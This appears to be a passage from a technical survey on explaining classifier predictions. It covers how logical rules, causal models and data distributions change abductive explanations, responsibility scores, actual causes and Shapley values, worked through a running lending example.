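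Gorji and Rubin prove that this shortening is general. One reason subsumes another if it covers every input the other covers, which for lists of conditions means that all its conditions also appear in the other. For any permitted input, every reason found without the rules is subsumed by at least one reason found with them. This is because a reason that guarantees the prediction for all inputs also guarantees it for the permitted ones, and removing any conditions that are now unnecessary, one at a time, produces a minimal reason. Rules therefore never lengthen the shortest reason, although the proposition does not limit how many reasons there are.

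The proof also shows how to compute the reasons under the rules with software that ignores rules. If $\varphi$ is the formula for the classifier's positive decisions and $\rho$ the formula for the rules, these reasons are exactly the ordinary reasons for $\rho\rightarrow\varphi$. This formula counts every impossible input as a positive decision, which in the lending example means setting $c=1$ to explain an approval. Counting impossible inputs as negative instead, with $\rho\wedge\varphi$, produces the longest reasons of all, because each reason then has to rule out the impossible inputs itself.

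To explain a rejection, the method swaps the roles of the two classes and so treats impossible applicants as rejected. Explanations of approvals therefore match a model with $c=1$ and explanations of rejections match one with $c=0$, but no single program behaves in both ways. The lender can rely on both kinds of explanation for real applicants, but cannot combine them to describe how the program would treat an arbitrary input.

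Gorji and Rubin also tested the method on data from a clinical trial of patients with head injuries. A decision tree trained on part of the 6,945 complete cases predicted whether a patient would have a favourable outcome, and it was right for about 76 percent of the test cases. The rules came from how the data was encoded. A category such as age group became several yes-or-no features, exactly one of which must be true.

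For one patient, the prediction came from a branch of the tree with five conditions. Without the rules, the sufficient reason had four: the patient was not in the sixth age group, was not in the seventh, and had a particular motor result and a particular pupil result. Applying the rules added a shorter reason, which replaced the two negative conditions about age with "in the first age group". The longer reason still held and applied to more patients. Gorji and Rubin return both, because choosing between them would require deciding whether brevity or generality matters more.

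In their second case study, Gorji and Rubin trained a tree to recognise when X has won a game of noughts and crosses, with 93 percent accuracy, and explained its prediction for a board where X had filled the top row. There were eight reasons without rules, eleven with the rule that no square can hold both symbols, and 46 when they added rules for legal play, under which X moves first and the players alternate. One of the 46 consists of three empty squares and an O in the bottom-right corner. They confirm that X must have won any legal game that ended this way, so the reason is correct even though it leaves out the three Xs in the top row.

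### Rules that multiply explanations

Cooper and Amgoud (2024) study this difficulty in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*. One of their examples has the same structure as the lending model with $c=1$, which considers only salary. Suppose the model rejects an applicant who has neither a job nor a high salary. Without the rule, her low salary is the only abductive explanation. Adding the rule makes her lack of a job a second complete explanation, because nobody without a job has a high salary. Cooper and Amgoud call this new explanation superfluous because the model ignores employment.

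Explanations can also be redundant. Suppose that only women can be pregnant, and that a classifier returns 1 for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. A pregnant woman then has two explanations, "woman" and "pregnant", but the second adds nothing because "woman" already covers everyone who is pregnant.

The number of unhelpful explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. In one extreme example, a classifier uses a single feature, and a rule makes that feature true exactly when about half or more of the others are true. With 21 features, any ten true features among the other 20 guarantee the prediction. If all 21 are true, the prediction has 184,756 explanations that contain only features the classifier doesn't use, and one that contains the feature it does use.

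Cooper and Amgoud trace all three problems to using the rules incompletely. Restricting the inputs excludes impossible combinations, but it doesn't account for the dependencies that the rules create between explanations. For example, "no job" implies "low salary", so the two are not independent explanations of the rejection.

Their repair compares how many permitted inputs each explanation covers. For a set $A$ of feature values, define its coverage as

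$$\mathrm{cov}(A)=\{\mathbf{x}\in\mathbb{F}:\ \mathcal{I}(\mathbf{x})\ \text{and}\ \mathbf{x}\ \text{has every value in}\ A\}.$$

A coverage-based explanation is a set $A$ of the instance's values that is sufficient under the rules, and no other such set $A'$ has $\mathrm{cov}(A)\subsetneq\mathrm{cov}(A')$. For the rejected applicant, "no job" covers only people with neither a job nor a high salary. "Low salary" covers those people and employed people with low salaries, so it is the only explanation left. In the extreme example, the feature that the classifier uses has the widest coverage, so the other 184,756 explanations are removed.

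The lending example gives the following results. The table lists the features in each explanation, and a semicolon separates alternatives.

| Applicant | No rule, $c=1$ | No rule, $c=0$ | With the rule | Rule and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, high salary (approved) | $\{S\}$ | $\{E,S\}$ | $\{S\}$ | $\{S\}$ |
| No job, low salary (rejected) | $\{S\}$ | $\{E\}$; $\{S\}$ | $\{E\}$; $\{S\}$ | $\{S\}$ |

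Adding a condition that the rules already imply does not change an explanation's coverage. For example, $\{E,S\}$ covers the same permitted applicants as $\{S\}$, so both pass the test for the approved applicant. Cooper and Amgoud therefore also require that no smaller subset qualify, which leaves $\{S\}$. In a final step, they keep only one of any remaining explanations with identical coverage and call it a preferred explanation.

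That final step can remove the wrong explanation. The earlier model returns the first of two features that are always equal, so "the first feature is 1" and "the second feature is 1" cover the same permitted inputs. Under the definition, either can be the preferred explanation, even though the model ignores the second feature. Coverage depends only on the model's behaviour on permitted inputs, so it cannot distinguish two features that never differ on those inputs.

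For the patient with a head injury, the repair would also keep the reason with four conditions, because it covers more patients, and delete the one with three. Gorji and Rubin considered a rule that favours broader reasons but decided against it because it can eliminate shorter ones. Someone who wants to know what the model does in general would probably choose the broader reason, while a doctor explaining one prediction might prefer the shorter one.

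Cooper and Amgoud propose seven properties that explanations should have. Of the types they compare, only preferred explanations computed over all permitted inputs have all seven. But two of the properties, independence and non-equivalence, restate the problems that the definition was designed to solve, so the result supports the definition less than it seems to.

Coverage-based explanations are harder to find than ordinary ones, so Cooper and Amgoud also offer a version that checks only a sample of inputs, such as a dataset. This in effect adds a rule that no other inputs exist. The resulting explanations can conflict. For example, if a sample contains mice and eagles but no platypuses, "it feeds its young milk" may explain why the mouse is a mammal and "it lays eggs" why the eagle is not, but a platypus does both.

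### Programs that generate altered inputs

An abductive explanation holds some values fixed and lets the others vary. Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, works in the opposite direction by changing feature values until the prediction changes. His method measures each feature's responsibility, the score for the strength of an actual cause. Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes causes that change an outcome alone from causes that need other changes alongside them. The other changes form a contingency set. If $\Gamma$ is the smallest contingency set for a feature, its responsibility is

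$$\frac{1}{1+|\Gamma|}.$$

A feature scores 1 if changing it alone can change the prediction, 1/2 if one other feature must change with it, and 0 if it is not a cause. Any features changed with it must be necessary, so a feature gets no credit for being changed alongside another that would have changed the prediction anyway.

Bertossi computes these scores with answer-set programming, in which a programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds their stable models. A stable model is a set of facts that satisfies the rules and contains no fact without support from them. In Bertossi's programs, each stable model describes one way to change the prediction.

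1. The program starts with the original input and a list of the values each feature can take.
2. As long as the prediction stays the same, a rule replaces one feature's value with another. Different choices lead to different stable models.
3. When the prediction changes, the program stops and marks the altered input as final.
4. A constraint eliminates any model that returns to the original input.
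5. Further rules list the features that differ between the original and final inputs and count them.

The classifier can be part of the program or an external black box that the program calls. Optional weak constraints, which the solver breaks as rarely as possible, keep only the altered inputs with the fewest changes.

Bertossi illustrates the method with a decision tree for deciding whether to play tennis. On sunny days the output is yes if the humidity is normal and no if it is high. On overcast days the output is always yes, and on rainy days it is yes only if the wind is weak. The input to explain is a sunny day with normal humidity and weak wind, for which the output is yes.

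Raising the humidity to high is enough to change the answer. Changing the outlook to rain or making the wind strong is not enough alone, but making both changes is. Humidity therefore has a responsibility of 1, while outlook and wind have 1/2 each.

Suppose that in this region it never rains when the wind is strong. Adding one line to the program eliminates every stable model that contains both rain and strong wind, and the only way left to change the answer is to raise the humidity.

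| Feature | Changes needed | Responsibility | Responsibility with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity | humidity | 1 | 1 |
| Outlook | outlook and wind | 1/2 | 0 |
| Wind | outlook and wind | 1/2 | 0 |

The lending example is similar. For the approved applicant, salary has a responsibility of 1 whatever $c$ is, because lowering it always leads to rejection. Without the rule, employment has a responsibility of 1 if $c=0$ and 0 if $c=1$. The rule forbids taking away her job while keeping her salary high, so it reduces employment's responsibility to 0 for $c=0$ and leaves it at 0 for $c=1$.

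Bertossi's weather rule applies to every altered input, including intermediate ones, and the program changes one feature at a time. If a constraint requires two features to be equal, the program can't change both without first producing an input in which they differ. The constraint would eliminate that intermediate input, so the program would find no alternative input even though changing both features is possible. Applying the constraint only to final inputs avoids this problem.

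*Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification* (Bertossi and Reyes, 2021) applies the method to a probabilistic tennis classifier with temperature as a fourth feature. For a rainy, hot day with normal humidity and weak wind, the program finds ten altered inputs that change the answer from yes to no. Only one of them changes a single feature, again setting humidity to high. A rule that excludes hot days with strong wind eliminates, among others, the version in which both humidity and wind change. The version with one change remains, so in this case the rule removes alternatives without affecting the main explanation.

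The case for such rules is partly practical. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals and Explanations* (2021), Bertossi argues that domain knowledge should influence both the definition of a score and its calculation, and that adding a rule to a logic program is much easier than rewriting a conventional program. These papers support the claim about convenience with small worked examples, but they do not test whether people understand a model better when its scores follow the rules.

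The same convenience makes it easy to mix rules about what can happen, such as "It never rains with a strong wind", with rules about what a person can change. Bertossi also suggests rules of the second kind, which keep a counterfactual actionable, meaning that the person concerned could bring it about. One example is that a loan applicant's age cannot decrease. Such rules are useful to someone who wants to know what to do next. But suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant only because she is over 60. Testing for this requires comparing her with a younger applicant who has the same finances. The rule excludes that comparison, so her age would have a responsibility of 0. Younger applicants exist, and the model is applied to them every day, so a rule about what one person can change should not be used to determine what caused her rejection.

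Responsibility also does not reflect how many of a feature's values would change the prediction, and rules alone do not correct this. A feature with a hundred possible values still scores 1 if only one of them would change the prediction. Bertossi describes an extended score that uses the average change in the prediction when the feature's new value is random. If the values are equally likely, this feature's score falls to about 0.01.

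The extended score needs a probability distribution over inputs, and a rule $\chi$ can enter by conditioning that distribution on the inputs that satisfy it:

$$P_\chi(B)=\frac{P(B\cap\chi)}{P(\chi)}.$$

Here $B$ is any set of inputs, and $\chi$ also stands for the set of inputs that satisfy the rule. Impossible inputs then have probability 0, and the rest keep their relative probabilities.

Those relative probabilities may still be wrong, because the rule excludes impossible combinations without correcting the assumed frequencies of the others. Suppose the lender assumes employment and salary are independent, with two thirds of applicants employed and one third earning a high salary. After conditioning on the rule, half of the applicants have a job and a low salary, and a quarter belong to each of the other two permitted groups. In the actual data, each of the three groups makes up a third.

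Some rules determine a value instead of excluding a combination. Bertossi and Reyes imagine a region where hot days always have normal humidity and all other days have high humidity. A filter could discard every altered input that breaks this pattern, but they suggest that the program could instead correct the humidity whenever it changes the temperature, so that lowering the temperature also raises the humidity. A list of permitted combinations is not enough for this, because it does not specify which feature should follow the other.

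## Filters built from a causal model

The equations of a structural causal model specify which features determine which others. In the lending example, the rule "high salary implies employed" only rules out a high salary without a job. A causal model could instead contain an equation stating that an applicant has a high salary exactly when she has a job and the job is well paid. Under this equation, removing her job also removes her high salary, but cutting her salary leaves her employed.

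This difference can reverse an explanation. Under the rule, the approved applicant's job had a responsibility of 0. Under the causal model, losing her job also gives her a low salary, and the lender rejects applicants with no job and a low salary. Her job is therefore a cause of her approval, whatever the lender's model outputs ($c$) for the impossible applicant. If $c=1$, the lender's model ignores employment, and her job is a cause only because the causal model's equation makes salary depend on having a job.

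### The conditions for an actual cause

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause formalizes this kind of reasoning. In a causal model $M$, a context $\mathbf{u}$ gives the values of the background factors, and these values determine every other variable. In the version Strobel and colleagues use, a set of variables $\mathbf{X}$ with actual values $\mathbf{x}$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions.

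1. AC1: the variables really have the values $\mathbf{x}$, and $\varphi$ really happens.
2. AC2: there are other values $\mathbf{x}'$ for $\mathbf{X}$, and a set $\mathbf{W}$ of other variables with actual values $\mathbf{w}$, such that $\varphi$ does not happen if $\mathbf{X}$ changes to $\mathbf{x}'$ while $\mathbf{W}$ stays at $\mathbf{w}$:

$$(M,\mathbf{u})\models[\mathbf{X}\leftarrow\mathbf{x}',\ \mathbf{W}\leftarrow\mathbf{w}]\,\neg\varphi.$$

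3. AC3: no smaller part of $\mathbf{X}$ meets the first two conditions.

An arrow in the formula sets a variable to a value and overrides its equation. Variables outside both sets follow their equations. The set $\mathbf{W}$ is the contingency. Its features keep their actual values, whereas the contingency sets in Bertossi's programs contain features that change together with the suspected cause. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* that if $\mathbf{W}$ is empty, AC2 is the everyday test of whether the outcome would have happened but for the cause.

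The mortgage example in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* shows why the definition needs contingencies. The bank checks only men's credit, so it turns Alice down without learning that her credit is bad. If she were a man, she would fail the credit check, and if her credit were good, the bank would still refuse her because she is a woman. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the everyday test alone. But Alice never failed a credit check, and if that fact stays fixed while her gender changes, she gets the loan. Changing her credit would not get her the loan under any contingency, so her gender is the cause.

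This contingency describes a man who has bad credit but has not failed the check, which never happens under the bank's procedure. The definition reaches the intuitive answer by using this impossible case. That does no harm here, because the bank's policy is fully written down and gives a definite answer for him. For a trained network, such a case may be out of distribution.

### A loan applicant with five features

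The main example from Strobel and colleagues is a network that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. It classifies an applicant as high risk if its output is at least 0.5. The inputs are five yes-or-no features: high income ($X_1$), negative cashflow ($X_2$), high expenses ($X_3$), unsecured exposure ($X_4$) and a guarantor ($X_5$). Income and the guarantor have no causes in the model, and the other three features follow the equations

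$$X_3=X_1\oplus U_3,\qquad X_2=(X_3\wedge\neg X_1)\oplus U_2,\qquad X_4=(X_2\wedge\neg X_5)\oplus U_4.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", so a background factor $U$ leaves the result unchanged when $U$ is 0 and reverses it when $U$ is 1. These factors stand for everything the model leaves out, such as thrift, which can keep an applicant's expenses low despite a high income.

The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network gives her a risk of 0.66. The table shows the decisive altered inputs.

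| Change | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | $X_5$ | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | high risk (0.66) |
| low expenses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | low risk (0.41) |
| no negative cashflow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | high risk |
| no negative cashflow, exposure held fixed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | low risk |

High expenses are a cause without any contingency. Negative cashflow is a cause only if unsecured exposure stays fixed. Changing the income, the exposure or the guarantor, alone or in combination, never makes her low risk, whatever else stays fixed. Every other set contains high expenses or negative cashflow, so AC3 excludes it.

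In the third row of the table, repairing the applicant's cashflow oddly gives her unsecured exposure that she did not have before. She has negative cashflow and no guarantor but no exposure, so her background factor $U_4$ must be 1, and the exclusive-or reverses the relationship for her. The contingency is needed only to undo this side effect. If the five features had no influence on one another, she would have the same two causes and neither would need a contingency.

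A second applicant shows how the causal model can change the causes. He does not have a high income or negative cashflow, but he has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. The network also classifies him as high risk. If the features are independent, there are three minimal causes: income with expenses, income with exposure, and expenses with exposure. With the model's equations, his lack of a high income is a cause by itself, because raising his income also changes his expenses. The pair of expenses and exposure is still a cause, provided his cashflow is held fixed.

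The causal model thus gives a shorter explanation, but that explanation relies on another reversed relationship. Strobel and colleagues introduce their equations with the idea that a high income can lead to high expenses, but in the equations for this applicant, a high income lowers his expenses and also gives him negative cashflow. The logic is sound, but a loan officer would have good reason to doubt this account of what would have happened.

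### How the search works

Checking every case by hand works for five features but not for many more. Each variable can be part of the suspected cause, stay fixed, or follow its equation, so $n$ variables allow up to $3^n$ cases. Strobel and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that tests many cases at once.

1. It takes candidate causes in order of size and skips any that contain a cause it has already found. This enforces AC3.
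2. For each candidate, it leaves open whether the other variables stay fixed or follow their equations. It calculates a range of values for each variable and, from these, a range that is certain to contain the network's output.
3. If the whole range is high risk, it rejects every case in the group. If the whole range is low risk, the candidate is a cause.
4. If the range includes both, it picks one undecided variable and splits the group in two, one half with that variable fixed and one with it following its equation. It then repeats the calculation for each half.

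The initial range for the first applicant's lack of a guarantor is 0.35 to 0.83. The algorithm splits on unsecured exposure, finds that both halves are entirely high risk, and rejects the lack of a guarantor as a candidate.

The method is exact because it discards a group only when no case in the group could succeed. It finished every test with up to 28 variables within a three-minute limit, while trying all cases one by one failed beyond 20 variables. With 28 variables, there can be about $2.3\times10^{13}$ cases. In the worst case, the algorithm has to examine more groups than there are cases, so its speed depends on rejecting large groups early.

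### How far the causal model changes the answer

Strobel and colleagues measured the effect of the equations by removing all the arrows between features and running the search again. They used random causal models made of "and" and "or" equations, and trained a network on inputs from each model. They counted an outcome as changed if the network's output moved by more than 0.3. After they excluded runs that hit the time limit, 111 instances remained.

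The search that assumed independence found 15,776 causes, 59 percent more than the search that used the equations, and they were 20 percent larger on average. It recovered only 33 percent of the minimal causes under the equations. Of the causes it found, 20.7 percent exactly matched a minimal cause, while 74.3 percent changed the prediction but contained more features than necessary. Strobel and colleagues classed the remaining 5.0 percent as spurious.

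This experiment uses the random causal model itself as the standard of correctness, so explanations that use the equations are true by definition. The results show that explanations depend heavily on whether a method uses the equations, but they cannot show that using them makes explanations better.

The case study is closer to a real decision. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program provides food assistance in the United States, and reviewers reinvestigate a sample of households each year to look for errors. Strobel and colleagues trained a network on 30,639 household records to predict which cases contain an error. Its inputs are ten facts about a household, such as whether it has an elderly member, and ten features that follow from those facts under the federal regulations, such as whether it has an elderly or disabled member.

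The test households that the network flagged for review had only 11 distinct profiles, and the study used all of them. Assuming independence raised the median number of causes per profile from 23 to 50. Across all 11 profiles, it produced 1,118 causes, of which 166 matched a cause under the regulations and 167, or 14.9 percent, counted as spurious.

Strobel and colleagues used "spurious" in a narrow sense. They changed the features in each cause, recalculated all the derived features from the regulations, and called the cause spurious if the household was still flagged. But AC2 also permits a test that keeps every other feature fixed, and this test produces exactly the altered input that the independence assumption uses. All 167 sets therefore still satisfy AC2 under the causal model, so each is an actual cause or contains one.

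The first loan applicant shows the conflict. Changing her negative cashflow and recalculating everything else leaves her at high risk, so this cause would be spurious by the case study's standard. Strobel and colleagues nevertheless list it as one of her two actual causes. The 14.9 percent figure measures how often a cause depends on freezing derived features, which is not an error under their own definition.

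The network was also a weak predictor. It was right for 62.8 percent of the test households, while always giving the more common answer would have been right for 60.3 percent. Strobel and colleagues argue that accuracy does not matter here because they are comparing ways to explain a fixed network. They acknowledge that their version of the regulations omits deductions, state waivers and special households, and that another causal model or predictor could give a different figure. Even with the equations, an explanation that lists 23 separate minimal causes for one household is hardly simple.

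The whole method handles only yes-or-no variables, because a continuous feature has infinitely many alternative values to try. Any mistake in the causal model also carries over to the method.

### Altered inputs that break the equations

Under AC2, a causal model adds altered inputs to the search without removing any, so it doesn't keep unrealistic inputs out of an explanation. A method that assumes features are independent changes the suspected features and holds all the others fixed. The causal search includes that same input, along with others in which some of the remaining features take the values given by their equations.

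In the loan example, a filter built from the causal model could not have removed any inputs. Each derived feature has its own background factor that can reverse it, so all 32 combinations of the five features are possible under the equations. The causal model only describes what follows from a change and contains no constraints.

The food-assistance model does contain constraints, since its ten derived features have no background factors. Only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ of the roughly one million combinations of 20 features agree with the regulations. But the search can break these constraints in two ways. It can change a derived feature directly, for example by making a household ineligible while it still meets every condition for eligibility. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that no caseworker could do this. The search can also hold a derived feature fixed while changing the facts behind it. For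 example, a household might lose its only elderly member, have no disabled member, and still count as having an elderly or disabled member.

The second problem is unavoidable in this model. Holding a derived feature fixed makes a difference only if its equation would have given another value, and the altered input then contradicts the equation. Every contingency that makes a difference therefore produces a household that cannot exist. No such household appeared in the training data, so the network's output for it may be as arbitrary as $c$ in the lending example.

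The search can produce a third kind of impossible household without overriding any equation. Two of the ten basic facts are whether a household's assets are at most \$2,750 and whether they are at most \$4,250. The causal model doesn't link these facts, so the search can make the first true and the second false. A single logical rule, that the first fact implies the second, excludes such households.

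An analyst can reduce these problems. The algorithm lets her restrict which features may be causes, so she could rule out changes to derived features. She could also add the rule about assets and forbid contingencies, so that all derived features follow the regulations. The altered inputs would then be consistent with everything she knows. But without contingencies, the method could no longer handle cases like Alice's, where freezing a fact distinguishes the real cause from one that never took effect.

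### Shapley values that follow a causal model

Shapley values can use the same causal information in their value function. *Causal Shapley Values* defines

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr],$$

where $do$ means that someone sets the known features to their values, and the unknown features then respond as the causal model implies. The conditional value function treats the known features as observations instead. Observing that someone has a high salary is evidence that she has a job, whereas giving someone a high salary does not give her one. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses another name, "do-Shapley values", for the same scores.

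*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses the conditional value function and averages only over feature orders in which known causes come before their effects, rather than over all orders. A cause then gets credit for everything it makes likely, and an effect gets credit only for what it adds. An analyst who prefers immediate causes can put effects first instead. The method needs only a partial order, so an analyst who knows that age precedes education can leave the other features unordered.

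The lending example shows how the methods differ. Suppose that two thirds of applicants have a job and half of those jobs are well paid, which reproduces the data. For the approved applicant, setting her employment to 1 gives her an even chance of a high salary, so $v(\{E\})=1/2$. Setting her salary to 1 leaves employment as it was, so $v(\{S\})$ is still $(2+c)/3$, as in the interventional calculation. With the other values also unchanged, the causal Shapley values are

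$$\phi_E=\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac12-\tfrac13\Bigr)+\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\tfrac{2+c}{3}\Bigr)=\tfrac14-\tfrac c6,\qquad \phi_S=\tfrac5{12}+\tfrac c6.$$

The asymmetric values use only the order in which employment comes first. They are $1/2-1/3=1/6$ for employment and $1-1/2=1/2$ for salary.

| Method | Employment | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | $(1-c)/6$ | $1/2+c/6$ |
| Conditional | $1/12$ | $7/12$ |
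| With the logical rule | $0$ | $2/3$ |
| Causal | $1/4-c/6$ | $5/12+c/6$ |
| Asymmetric | $1/6$ | $1/2$ |

The causal scores still depend on the impossible applicant, who is well paid but has no job, even though the causal model is correct. Setting salary by intervention creates such applicants because it overrides the equation that ties salary to employment. The asymmetric scores avoid this problem because they include salary only when employment is also included.

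*Causal Shapley Values* splits each score into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the feature's effect on the model's output while the other unknown features keep their distribution, and the indirect effect comes from changing that distribution. For employment, the direct part is $(1-c)/6$, which equals the interventional score, and the indirect part is $1/12$. If $c=1$, the direct part is 0, which shows that the program ignores employment, although the total is still $1/12$. Reporting both parts would let a reader separate the program's use of a feature from that feature's effect on other features.

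The argument for including indirect effects is based on how people explain things. *Causal Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. The interventional scores are the same for a 13-degree day in autumn and a 13-degree day in winter, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Causal Shapley values give the season some credit because it influences the temperature. They would give it none if the temperature influenced the season, or if a hidden common cause explained the correlation. Conditional scores would be the same in all three cases.

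Janzing and colleagues would object that the season has no effect on this program. *Causal Shapley Values* openly sets aside their distinction between a real feature and the number entered into the algorithm. The disagreement is about which of the two causal questions an explanation should answer, so better estimation could not resolve it.

Asymmetric values can shift all the credit from the feature the model uses to the feature that causes it in the world. The earlier model returns the first of two features that are always equal. If the second causes the first in the world, the only order that remains puts the second feature first, so the second gets the whole 1/2 and the first gets 0, although the model uses only the first. Frye and colleagues regard this as a strength, since someone may want to give all the credit to the root cause.

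Their experiment with census data shows why that could be useful. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000, then calculated asymmetric Shapley values with age, sex, native country and race placed before the other eight features. Sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, which accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85 percent accuracy. The asymmetric value is larger because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses. An auditor looking for inequality would want to know that, but it doesn't show that the network responds strongly to the entry for sex.

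*Causal Shapley Values* also objects that fixing the order can let a causal link with no effect change an explanation more than it should. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is true, and both values are equally common. For a prediction of 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. If an analyst adds a causal link of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, while the causal Shapley values stay at 1/4.

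Neither method requires every equation of a structural model. In the software package *shapr* (2025), the user supplies a partial causal order and, for causal Shapley values, also states which groups of features share hidden causes. This takes much less work than specifying a full structural model, but the scores still depend on the user's causal assumptions.

### Scores for one particular case

Causal Shapley values simulate what would happen to applicants in general. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, propose counterfactual Shapley values, which also use what is known about the individual. Their basic quantity compares the actual outcome with the outcome if some features had taken values from a randomly drawn case:

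$$\mathrm{NTE}(Z)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y-Y_{Z(\mathbf{u}')}(\mathbf{u})\bigr].$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ represents the individual's background factors, as far as they can be inferred from the data, and $\mathbf{u}'$ represents those of the random case. The features in $Z$ take their values from the random case, and everything else responds as it would for this individual. A feature's score is its average contribution to this difference over all orderings of the features.

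The approved applicant must have a well-paid profession, because she has both a job and a high salary. If she had no job, her salary would not be high, but if her salary were low, she would still have a job. The calculation therefore never includes the impossible applicant. It attributes 1/6 to employment and 1/2 to salary for any value of $c$.

Using more information about the individual removed the problem in one case, but not for a rejected applicant with no job and a low salary. Here the method also sets the salary to high while the applicant remains unemployed. The scores are then $-1/3+c/6$ for employment and $-c/6$ for salary.

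Lee and colleagues tested the method on images of coloured digits. In their data, zeros are white, so changing a zero's hue has no effect on the image. One classifier saw the colours and another saw only greyscale versions. Conditional Shapley values were identical for the two classifiers. Causal Shapley values differed between them but still gave hue some credit for the colour classifier's predictions on zeros. The range of possible counterfactual Shapley values for hue on those predictions always included 0. A second test, on whether a classifier for open mouths relied on smiles, used 20 photographs for each combination of the two features and gave similar results.

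Both tests use small causal models for which the expected answer seems clear. In practice, data rarely determine what would have happened to a particular individual, so the first test reports ranges. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) applies such scores to sequences of actions and handles this uncertainty with an assumption. If an action's circumstances are unchanged, the simulation repeats the observed action. Otherwise, it draws a new one. This makes the calculation possible, but the scores then depend partly on the assumption.

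*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* also uses contingencies, but weights them. Its method, Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI), draws a set of suspected causes, a set of variables to hold fixed, and alternative values for the suspects. It then tests whether the outcome would persist if the suspects kept their values and whether it would change if they took the alternatives. PCI averages the results over many draws to produce a score. This score measures the share of the total weight on contingencies that reveal a cause, whereas the Halpern–Pearl definition requires only one such contingency.

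The weights can reflect how ordinary a contingency is. In one of the paper's examples, a person drops a lit match far from a petrol station, the match sets a squirrel's tail alight, and the squirrel runs to the pumps. The match is an actual cause of the fire, just as it would be if dropped beside a pump, but PCI can give the distant match a lower score by giving little weight to freak circumstances. The weights therefore act as a graded filter on contingencies. The analyst chooses them, so two analysts can reach different scores from the same causal model.

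Holding variables fixed matters as much here as it does when identifying actual causes. In a version of the mortgage example where the bank sometimes departs from its policy, PCI ranks Alice's credit above her gender without contingencies, but ranks her gender first when they are included. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a score is positive exactly when the suspect is an actual cause.

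Sampling lets PCI handle larger problems, but it can miss a cause that only a rare contingency reveals. With a 60-minute limit, the exact search used for comparison failed at 17 variables, while PCI continued to between 73 and 145 variables and still identified the right cause 85 percent of the time at 89. In a deployed model for valuing houses, SHAP concentrated the credit on a few features late in the causal chain, while PCI spread it over earlier ones. The correct attribution for that model is unknown, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more accurate.

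PCI also needs a causal model that can simulate the outcome. That suits a valuation model built as a causal model. To explain an ordinary network, an analyst would have to build a causal model of its inputs and attach the network to it. Whenever PCI held a feature at a value different from the one its equation gives, the score could again depend on network outputs that the training data did not determine.

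## Filters learned from correlations in the data

A lender may have nobody who can write domain rules or a causal model, but it has records of past applicants. In the running example, those records contain no unemployed high earners, so an explanation method can learn to avoid altered inputs that combine unemployment with high income. The method can estimate how likely each replacement value is, define a region of realistic inputs, extract rules from the records, or train a generative model to fill in missing features.

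### Drawing features from their conditional distribution

The conditional value function averages the model's output over applicants who share the known features. Half of the employed applicants have a high salary, so for the approved applicant $v(\{E\})=1/2$. Every high earner has a job and gets approved, so $v(\{S\})=1$. With $v(\emptyset)=1/3$ and a value of 1 for both features together, the scores are

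$$\phi_E=\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac12-\tfrac13\Bigr)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac1{12},\qquad \phi_S=\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\tfrac13\Bigr)+\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\tfrac12\Bigr)=\tfrac7{12}.$$

The scores no longer depend on $c$, the output for the impossible applicant. Employment scores 1/12 because having a job makes a high salary more likely, and it would score the same in a model that ignores employment.

With two yes-or-no features, the lender can find these values by counting. With ten continuous features, probably no past applicant matches the present one exactly, and there are 1,024 subsets of features. Many tools avoid the difficulty by treating the features as independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that this can give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model, and extend KernelSHAP to handle dependent features. The choice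 of software still matters, because the popular package *shap* mainly estimates interventional scores, while *shapr* estimates conditional ones (*Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, 2025).

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) divides the estimators into two families. One family, Monte Carlo estimators, draws values for the unknown features, runs the model on each completed input and averages the outputs. An empirical method takes those values from training examples with similar values for the known features. A parametric method assumes that the data follow a standard distribution, such as the multivariate normal, and uses its formula. A generative method trains a flexible model to produce the values. One such model is the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns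 to generate examples like those in its training data.

Monte Carlo estimators still run the model on altered inputs, so a poor estimate of the distribution lets impossible ones back in. Suppose the estimator wrongly assumes that a share $q$ of high earners have no job. Then $v(\{S\})=1-q+qc$, and the scores become

$$\phi_E=\tfrac1{12}+\tfrac{q(1-c)}2,\qquad \phi_S=\tfrac7{12}-\tfrac{q(1-c)}2.$$

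If $q$ is 0.1, employment scores about 0.13 when $c=0$ and 0.08 when $c=1$. The arbitrary output affects the explanation in proportion to the filter's error.

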